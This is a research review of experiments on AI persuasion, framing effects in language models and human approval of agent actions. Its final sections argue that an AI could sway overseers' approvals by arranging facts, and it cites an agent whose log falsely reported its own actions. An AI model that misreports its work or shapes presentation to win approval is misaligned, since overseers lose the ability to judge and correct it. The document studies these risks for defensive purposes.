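Rahman and colleagues varied two features of the AI's replies independently, giving four groups of 60 people. In half the conversations, the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with an extravert. In half, it tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values. In those conversations, every reply had to mention at least one fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household, and connect it to a point about the companies. Each comparison could therefore use all 240 people, 120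 with the feature and 120 without it, and the researchers could also test whether the two features reinforced each other.

This kind of tailoring is emphasis framing. Participants know their own income and can read the figures on the cards, but the AI chooses which figures to connect to which parts of their lives.

### Measuring movement towards the AI

To measure how far apart two rankings are, the researchers took each company's place in one ranking and its place in the other, and added up the differences:

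distance = sum, over the three companies, of |place in one ranking − place in the other|

movement towards the AI = distance before the conversation − distance after it

Suppose the AI argues for the order A, B, C and a participant starts with C, A, B. Company C is two places away from where the AI puts it, and A and B are one place away each, so the distance is 4, the largest possible with three companies. After the conversation, the participant ranks them A, C, B. Company A is now where the AI puts it and the other two are each one place off, so the distance is 2. The participant has moved two places towards the AI's order, half of the original distance.

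The average distance before the conversation was 2.65. About 15% of participants already agreed with the AI's ranking, so they could not move any closer to it.

### What tailoring changed

Tailoring the arguments to people's circumstances raised the share who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2% (d of about 0.56). It also moved people further towards the AI's ranking. For any cut-off on the movement scale, the odds of moving at least that far were about twice as high with tailored arguments (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

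The shares for the four separate groups follow from the published totals:

| Changed their ranking | General arguments | Arguments tailored to circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Flat style | 27% | 55% |
| Style matched to personality | 43% | 63% |

Matching the AI's style to personality had no reliable effect. The share of participants who changed their ranking was 40.8% without matching and 53.3% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Participants moved towards the AI by about the same amount in both cases, an average of 1.25 places without matching and 1.22 with it. Style could still matter, because participants barely noticed the matching but easily noticed the tailored arguments. Matching may have had less effect because it was a weaker treatment.

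The next table compares the 120 people who heard tailored arguments with the 120 who did not. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100. The "shift in investment ratings" is how much the rating of the AI's first choice rose relative to that of its last choice.

| Measure | General arguments | Tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (places) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
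| Share of the initial gap closed | 36% | 58% |
| Shift in investment ratings towards the AI's ranking | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| "The AI's ranking is right" (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trust in the AI's performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Liking for the AI (1 to 5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Feeling influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |

If tailoring the arguments changed people's minds about the companies, it should have affected their investment ratings as well as their rankings. Yet the ratings moved by the same amount whether or not the AI tailored its arguments. Both results can be right, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in ratings runs from about −9 to +10 points, which leaves room for a modest effect. But tailoring may have affected how people ranked the companies, which the AI was explicitly arguing about, more than how much they wanted to own them. Tailoring increased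 the total change in people's rankings by 0.70 places but their movement towards the AI's view by only 0.50, so some of the extra change did not favour the AI.

### Influence that the ratings missed

Tailoring changed only one of the eight opinions about the AI that participants gave afterwards. People felt more influenced, but they did not find the AI detectably more correct, intelligent, trustworthy or likeable. A company that monitored its adviser through user ratings would therefore have seen almost no change while the adviser's influence on decisions grew.

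"Not detectably" still allows for some change. A follow-up analysis could rule out only changes larger than 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the increase in feeling influenced. For liking, it could not rule out even those larger changes. The feeling of influence is also hard to interpret because participants reported it after ranking the companies again, and someone who has just changed an answer has an obvious reason to say the conversation affected it.

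Rahman and colleagues also stress that people who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it while judging it less correct. They take this as a sign that scepticism does not produce resistance. A simpler explanation is that people closed about half of the gap wherever they started. Those who began at a distance of 4 still disagreed with the AI more at the end than those who began at 2, so they judged it less correct.

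Still, ratings are a poor guide to how advice affects people. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory fact-checking experiment with 98 participants. The style of advice people liked best was not the one that went with the largest gains in accuracy, although the advice differed in content as well as style.

### What the comparison isolates

The AI had the same evidence and followed the same sequence of argument with and without tailoring, and the researchers rotated the six rankings within every group. A separate language model rated the transcripts without seeing the group labels, and by its ratings the AI used about the same share of the evidence in each condition. The extra movement therefore came from connecting that evidence to the participant's life.

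An adviser can give a user new reasoning by connecting facts the user already has. Someone close to retirement may know their age and see that a company's earnings are volatile without having connected the two. Pointing out the connection is useful advice, and an honest adviser would do it.

Tailoring can also falsely suggest that the AI chose its ranking for the participant. The ranking was fixed without regard to the participant's circumstances, and participants learned this only at the end. If they took the personal references as a sign that the ranking was chosen for them, they drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading presentation. However, tailoring did not lead people to rate the ranking as more correct, which counts against this explanation.

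The experiment does not measure the total effect of presentation, because every group talked to an AI that argued for a ranking. No group ranked the companies twice without an AI, so some of the 27% who changed their ranking in the plainest group might have done so anyway. But the rankings the AI argued for were rotated without regard to participants' views, which allows a rough estimate of the AI's overall influence. People who changed their minds for their own reasons would, on average, have moved no closer to the AI's ranking. Across all four groups, participants moved 1.23 places closer to it, nearly half of the average initial distance.

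That is a large effect for an adviser with no new facts. It appeared even though participants had studied the evidence and committed to a ranking before seeing the AI's advice. In the shopping experiment, reading in that order weakened the effect of AI summaries. Some of the effect here may be reasonable deference, since participants could see the AI's ranking next to their own and believed it was a considered judgment.

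Since there was no correct ranking, the experiment cannot show that anyone made a worse decision. It also tested people when they were easiest to persuade. The companies were nearly tied, the participants had learned about them only minutes earlier, and nobody had money at stake.

### Tailoring in other experiments

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found much less in a comparable test with 407 people in Britain and the same model, GPT-5.4. Participants read that experts had recommended a budget to cover the risks of a flood barrier in an invented city. The AI then used the same prepared points with everyone to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it explained those points with analogies and terms from their work, studies or hobbies.

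On its own, this tailoring reduced the AI's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. A warm tone with greetings, praise and emojis also reduced it, but combining the two worked about as well as the plain version. People's decisions did not detectably differ between versions. With each version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

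The two experiments differed in whether the personal details were relevant to the decision. A participant's age, income and household affect how much investment risk they should take, but their hobby has no bearing on how much a city should set aside for floods. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the irrelevant references may have diluted the arguments. Tailoring may work when it gives people a reason that applies to them and fail when it only adds personal details to a reason they have already heard. That would fit both results, but neither experiment tested it.

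The largest body of evidence concerns political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. They gave some models information about the person, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, and trained others to use such information. The average effect of a conversation was about 9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method of personalization added as much as 1 point.

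In the stock experiment, by comparison, tailoring increased movement towards the AI by half. People's political opinions are probably firmer than their first impressions of three unnamed companies, and mentioning a personal fact in every reply, as the AI was instructed to do, is unusually heavy tailoring. The 24-point figure also comes from 240 people, and small experiments that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. These are reasons to expect a smaller effect from tailoring in general.

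### Persuasion by the quantity of claims

If personal appeals do so little in political conversations, most of AI's persuasiveness must come from something else. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across all conditions, the number of checkable factual claims explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the AI was.

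One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time when told to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims did not seem to be what made the conversations persuasive, since telling a model to make up evidence did not make it more persuasive.

A correlation between claims and persuasion could arise because better persuaders make more claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a direct test. They first set AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI shifted opinions further than the debaters did, and it still led by 4.1 points after 43 of them had practised for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI.

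The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' pace. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, and it waited about a minute and a half before sending each one. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limited AI lost its lead but still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points, about 70% of its usual effect, with a third of the claims. The limit changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. For example, long replies that arrive at once may leave people less chance to think of objections.

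In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI talk to Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and measured how far their belief fell on a 100-point scale. In one version, the AI had to persuade them without evidence or reasoned argument, though it still said that the theory was false. It mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy.

| Topic | Change to the AI | Effect before the change | Effect after it |
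|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, 2025 | Told to supply facts | 8.3 points | 10.6 points |
| Political opinions, 2026 | Held to human length and speed | 13.9 points | 9.7 points |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Told to be brief | 10.9 points | 13.8 points |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Told to avoid evidence and argument | 10.9 points | 3.8 points |

About a third of the effect on conspiracy beliefs remained when the AI gave no evidence. The true share may be closer to a quarter, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points even when the AI talked about something unrelated.

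The third row is compatible with the comparison with debaters. Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut the number of claims by a third, and Costello and colleagues found no drop in the effect. But they could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. In the comparison with debaters, the effect fell by roughly 2.6 points each time the number of claims halved, so removing a third of them would reduce it by about 1.5 points. A plausible reading of both studies is that the first dozen relevant claims produce most of the effect and later ones add less and less.

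### Opinions and actions

Facts seem to matter less when the aim is to get people to do something. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Of eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was the best for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points compared with a control conversation, while a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

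Information had a large effect, 16 points, but it did no better than strategies that give people less information about the issue, such as building up from small commitments or helping people plan how they will act. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the petition and only needed to act.

The researchers also report that a method's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on signing, but they compared few methods. The first experiment had 15 conditions, so a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

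The kind of fact may matter too, since facts about what an action would achieve may persuade people to act when facts about the cause do not. In the last of the experiments with human experts, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI that explained what each donation would achieve raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

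Information matters when an overseer has doubts about an AI's proposal and must form an opinion. But an overseer who is already inclined to approve it needs only a push to click the button, and that push need not contain any facts.

### A listener who already has the facts

An AI that persuades through information may still persuade a listener who has the same information, depending on why claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations but cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list of arguments might be more likely to include one that the listener finds convincing, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

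Shared information blocks the first of these only if the listener has already given each fact its proper weight. The second still works when the listener has the facts but has not thought of the argument, and the third works whether or not the facts are new. Shared information should help most against false claims, because a listener with the record can look them up. But the listeners in these conversations mostly could not detect false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

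Existing knowledge protects people only modestly. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Believers in conspiracy theories who said they had heard many counterarguments changed their views about as much as everyone else. In the stock experiment, the more experienced investors moved 0.96 places towards the AI and the less experienced moved 1.40, but the difference was not reliable after correction for the number of tests. Experience also did not clearly reduce the effect of tailoring. None of these people had all of the AI's information, so they are imperfect stand-ins for an overseer who does.

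In the stock experiment, which comes closest to that situation, the AI still had considerable influence. Using only facts the listener could already see, it closed about a third of the gap between its ranking and the listener's with general arguments, and more than half with tailored ones. These figures apply to options that were nearly tied, and the formal limits on persuasion suggest that they would shrink quickly as the evidence came to favour one option. An overseer is in much the same position as the participants when choosing between several acceptable plans, but not when trying to spot a clearly dangerous one, provided they understand the evidence that makes it dangerous.

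An overseer can easily prevent tailoring by giving the AI no personal information, though an AI that works with someone for months may infer much of it. The influence that remains without tailoring is harder to remove. Rahman and colleagues suggest showing users, before any personalized argument begins, how the same evidence can support different rankings. Their experiment produced examples of this, since the AI argued for all six rankings from the same three cards, but each participant heard only one of the arguments. An overseer could ask the AI to argue for a different ranking to see how easily it can do so.

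## Language models given the same question in two wordings

A language model can pass on the frame in a question, so that a nervous investor who asks about the chance of failure gets more cautious advice than a hopeful one facing the same odds. It can also add a frame of its own, for example by summarising a mixed review in harsher terms than the reviewer used. Asking an AI to argue the other side is a useful check only if its judgment does not depend on the wording of the request. Similarly, asking one model to check another's presentation helps little if the same wording affects both.

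### Advice about the same odds

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on 240 high-stakes decisions, with 60 in each of four areas: health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In one decision, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The researchers used success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each model was given only one version per conversation and had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

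The two versions are logically equivalent, since a 60% chance of a good outcome leaves a 40% chance of anything else. Coming from a real user, they might still convey different information, because someone who mentions failure may be worried, and an adviser could reasonably respond to that. Here the wording came from a template, so it gave no information about anyone. The scenarios also don't give the size of the possible gain or loss, so "uncertain" is often a sensible answer and no answer is clearly correct.

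The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, but switched it between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice one step towards caution, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no | Rise in risk rating with loss wording (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
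| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average considerably. The other six changed their advice about 27% of the time.

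Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes might be random. To check, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers disagreed in 34.32% of comparisons between frames and in 7.12% of comparisons within the same frame, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect.

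The same test gives a reason not to rank models by how easily wording sways them. Claude changed its advice less often than Gemini in the main experiment, but more than twice as often with the conversational prompts (32.0% versus 14.1%).

Loss wording raised the models' risk ratings most when the odds were poor, by 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success compared with 0.11 at 80%. This may be partly due to the size of the stated number. When success is 20% likely, the loss version gives an 80% chance of failure, which may seem to justify a firm "no", while the gain version gives only a 20% chance of success. Loss wording also raised the models' ratings of their own confidence by 0.79 points at a 20% chance of success and lowered them by 0.14 at 80%, which fits this explanation. But it raised them slightly at 60% too, where the gain version has the larger number, so the negative wording seems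 to have some effect of its own.

When the researchers replaced both versions with the same sentence giving both probabilities, disagreement fell to 6.68%, about the level of random variation. It fell because the two prompts had become identical, not because the model had become more resistant to framing. The replacement sentence gives the chance of success first, which might tilt the advice. Still, a program can make this substitution automatically, and it worked much better than telling the models to ignore the wording, which left disagreement at 22.8%.

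Three people rated 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that replies to the loss wording made the action sound riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and gave more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). The experiment did not test whether users would act on the difference. But a worried user who asks about losses may mistake the effect of their own wording for independent confirmation of the worry.

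### Reading more before choosing

If a model relies on wording because it has little else to go on, more information should make it rely on wording less. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models a sure option and a gamble in four stories modelled on the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Depending on the condition, a model either had no cards or could open up to two, three or four of seven cards before choosing. The cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The six models answered without writing out any reasoning first and made 11,519 choices in total.

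The table shows how many percentage points more often each model took the sure option with gain wording than with loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

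Chandramouli and Gernand treated a gap of 10 points as the smallest that matters in practice. They called a combination of model and card limit "swayed" if its gap was at least that large and statistically distinguishable from zero, and "within threshold" if the whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and 10. Of the 18 combinations, 10 were swayed, 2 were within threshold (GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two) and 6 were inconclusive.

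The smaller gaps do not show that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as delays, side effects or wider damage. Without cards, the models already chose the sure option in at least 83% of runs with the gain wording, so these reasons could mainly change their answers to the loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the models were still just as sensitive to wording. The change in format may also have had an effect, because the models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them.

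The frames were also not fully equivalent. As in the original disease problem, the description of the sure option stated only half of its outcome. Some cards supplied the other half, but this probably doesn't explain GPT-4.1's improvement. With loss wording, the missing half was on the card headed "Benefits", which GPT-4.1 opened in only 12% of runs when it could open two cards. Yet its choices of the sure option with loss wording rose from 38% to 89%. The slant of the other cards is a more likely cause.

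The remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came almost entirely from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in that story in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% for both models in every other story. The mention of death may have caused the difference, or the models may have been reproducing the well-known answers that people give to this problem.

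Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the stories and cards to 198 students at Penn State. After opening no cards or one, students took the sure option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. After two or three cards, they took it 4 percentage points less often with gain wording than with loss wording, and after four cards, 6 points more often.

The experiment cannot show that reading more protected the students from the effect of wording. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses. The effect of wording therefore cannot be separated from the effects of topic and tiredness, and students did open fewer cards in the later stories. They also chose how many cards to open, and those who opened four may have been more careful to begin with. It is also unclear whether the gap disappeared. The confidence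 interval after four cards runs from −6 to 17 points, so an effect nearly as large as the original 19 points could remain.

### Whether reasoning models resist framing

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles and found evidence that some resist framing. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to whether outcomes were gains or losses and to the order of the options. This group included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning versions of the open models Qwen and Olmo. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5, were sensitive to both.

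However, the gain and loss versions were different gambles, not two wordings of the same one. In one gain version, the model chose between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $3,500. In the loss version, it chose between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $3,500, so the sure option would leave a person $3,500 poorer instead of $3,500 richer.

The scoring creates a further problem. Ge and colleagues measured consistency as

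1 − the average of |share choosing an option as a gain − (1 − share choosing it as a loss)|

A chooser therefore gets a perfect score by always picking opposite options in the two versions. A person who takes the sure $3,500 but gambles to avoid the sure loss gets a perfect score, even though this is the pattern people show in the disease problem. A cautious person who takes the sure option both times scores zero. This may be why people appeared less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

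The experiment does support a narrower conclusion. Reasoning models nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff, whichever option came first, so this change in presentation had little effect on them. Framing cannot affect a choice based only on average payoff, but that method cannot settle a choice when the averages are equal, as in the disease problem, or when the payoffs are not stated, as in the advice that Zhang and colleagues studied. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both experiments. Its choices were stable when it could calculate an answer, but about a third of its advice changed when it could not.

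*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also suggests that reasoning helps. Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, two versions of a life-or-death vote. Models chose option B in 4.3% of runs with one version and 68.8% with the other. Each version leaves out something that the other states, although Wang and Zhang call them logically equivalent. The first states that anyone who chooses A will survive, but not that everyone survives if most people choose B. The second includes the fact about B, but leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe. These omissions account for at least part of the 64-point difference.

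The difference was 25 points when models reasoned before answering and 76 when they did not. Reasoning could help a model work out the unstated outcomes. But this analysis was exploratory, and the runs with reasoning did not come from a matched set of models.

A model's answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns quick decisions with probabilities attached. In a well-known framing problem, Jev chose the sure option every time with gain wording and 97% of the time with loss wording, but loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points. In an adapted version, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points. A company that sends a case to a human whenever the probability of the chosen option falls below a cut-off could therefore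 treat the two wordings differently even when the model's answer is the same.

Larger models may also be less affected by framing. *DeFrame* (2026), which tests models for social bias using positive and negative wordings, reports that the difference in results between the two wordings generally shrinks as models get larger, though not in every setting. None of the experiments described here included the most capable models of late 2026, so we don't yet know how framing affects them.

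### Results that are only partly about framing

Some large published framing effects also include the effects of ordinary rewording or changed content. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that reframing a dilemma without altering its facts reversed 28.6% of models' decisions. The main experiment used three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Paraphrases with no intended frame reversed between 11% and 23% of decisions on average, depending on the model and the part of the text reworded. Making an option more vivid had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Wording that stressed a particular value had a larger effect, but some of those rewrites changed the content. For example, one turned a post with "harmful ideology" into a contested idea that opens a debate.

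In *FramingQA* (2026), models gave inconsistent answers about a fact when one version of the question named the right answer and another named a wrong one. Those are different questions, and the version that names a wrong answer can contain a false assumption.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, choose between baskets of prizes whose contents they had to pay to see. When the game offered one basket as a default, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all earned the same average of 179.5 points, which suggests that they accepted it every time. People earned 175. Without a default, the four models earned between 143 and 163. Accepting the default was a good strategy because it was the basket with the most prizes, but a model with this habit might accept a default just as readily from someone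 who chose it to mislead.

### Summaries that change the tone

A model can also introduce a frame that was not in its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

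| Model | Reviews | News interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Nearly all the changes were to or from "neutral". Summaries turned a positive source negative, or a negative source positive, in at most 4% of cases for any model. In reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

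Some of these changes may be labelling errors. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer likes a tablet's apps and speed but is disappointed and is returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, although the summary mentions both the praise and the return. A summary also has to leave things out, so a change of tone usually comes from changing the emphasis rather than rewording the same facts. Alessa and colleagues did not test whether the changes affected readers, though the shopping experiment with AI summaries shows that a summary's tone can change people's opinions.

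Telling Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and preserve the tone barely helped. The instruction lowered the rate from 21.9% to 21.0% on news and raised it slightly on reviews.

All four models were already old or small in 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. The 21.86% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often current models change the tone of what they summarise.

### Using a model to check another's presentation

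A model that checks for slanted wording has to detect it without letting it distort the model's assessment of the facts. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording Chinese news headlines changed how misleading and how severe models judged them to be, in four separately developed model families. Some change in the misleadingness judgments is appropriate, since a sensational headline may well be more misleading than a plain one. The change in severity is more worrying if both headlines describe the same event.

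Checking a sentence for framing is easier for a model that also has the original fact. In *JANUS* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, receives a fact, a sentence based on it and the goal of the institution that the text serves. It scores the sentence 1 if the wording makes the goal look better than a neutral statement would, −1 if it makes the goal look worse, and 0 otherwise. Softening bad news and adding reassurance both count as favourable. Because the method scores sentences, it needs a separate check for facts that the text leaves out.

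Adding more checkers may not help if they share a weakness. Loss wording raised the average risk rating of all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so it would also raise the average rating from a panel of those models. Showing each model both wordings is a better use of effort. Unlike a person, a model in a new conversation has no memory of its first answer, so an overseer can replace each success rate with the matching failure rate, ask again and compare the answers. At the rates in the conversational test, about a third of questions would produce a disagreement, and roughly a fifth of those disagreements would be random. A disagreement shows that the advice depends on more than the facts, but not which answer is better.

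## Approval screens with the same facts arranged differently

AI agents carry out tasks themselves, such as searching files and sending emails, and many ask a person before taking a step with outside consequences. These requests often have a correct answer to check against, because the user has told the agent what it must not do, whereas a model's advice about an investment may not have one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses such requests to compare four approval screens, two of which hold the same facts in different arrangements.

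In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put into the file earlier.

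The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of the four screens to 20 of them. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in all. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The next gave the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps in time order.

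The fourth screen held the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence. It highlighted the relevant earlier steps and displayed a statement above the buttons, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Someone reading the log could work out that statement by finding and connecting two entries. The screen included no verdict on whether the action broke the user's rule.

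| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

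People approved 8.3 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence screen than with the log. After adjustment for the type of task, its length, the order of the requests and differences between people and scenarios, the difference was −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, which includes zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the estimate implies roughly a 90% chance that the consequence screen reduces unsafe approvals. The study was also exploratory, since the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. To have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, they would have needed about 80 people per screen instead of 20.

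The other differences between these two screens were small. The adjusted difference in approvals of safe requests was −1.7 points (−10.9 to 7.5), and in comprehension it was 5.1 points (−4.1 to 14.8). The clearest result was that people decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the consequence screen (0.1 to 11.0).

A screen can reduce unsafe approvals just by making people deny more of everything. Signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement in judgment. It measures sensitivity, meaning how well people tell two kinds of case apart, as

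sensitivity = Z(share of unsafe requests denied) − Z(share of safe requests denied)

where Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. By this measure, sensitivity was 1.26 with the short description, 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the consequence screen. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.60 and people had only become readier to deny, as they did with the consequence screen, unsafe approvals would still have fallen from 32.5% to about 27%. So roughly two thirds of the 8.3 points may reflect extra caution and one third better judgment, although with so few decisions this split is very uncertain.

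Adding facts made a larger difference than rearranging them. Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the short description to 32.5% with the full log. This drop of 22.5 points, with a rough 95% interval of about 10 to 35 points, is good evidence for giving overseers the full record. But people with the full record still approved about a third of the requests that broke the user's rule, even though nobody had arranged the log to mislead them. The experiment compared a neutral arrangement with a helpful one, so it did not measure how much harm a manipulative one would do.

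### Whether presentation can defeat full-visibility oversight

The argument that it can has four premises:

1. The overseer can see every fact the AI has.
2. The overseer has limited attention, and so may not find and connect all the facts that matter.
3. The AI chooses how to arrange the facts.
4. With limited attention, the overseer's decision depends on the arrangement.

The AI can therefore change some decisions without hiding anything. But it can get a particular action approved only if some arrangement is persuasive enough and it can tell which one. Without this knowledge, it would sometimes choose a layout that led to a rejection when another would have led to approval.

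"Defeat" also needs a definition. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, presentation defeats oversight to the extent that it cancels this reduction. Under it, an overseer who has read every fact but stops no harmful actions provides no effective oversight.

The premise that the overseer sees everything is hard to satisfy, because many logs contain the AI's own account of what it did. In a small study (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*), one person used an agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the basket. The person believed this, but the basket in the browser held only two. To catch a false report like this, an overseer needs a record made independently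 of the agent.

Strictly, "every fact" would include the AI's reasons for choosing one arrangement over another. If an overseer knew that an AI had drafted five summaries and kept the most persuasive, they would have good reason to ask for the other four. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions. If the overseer cannot see the AI's actual reasons, they do not quite have every fact, and the argument is about oversight that shows every fact about the task.

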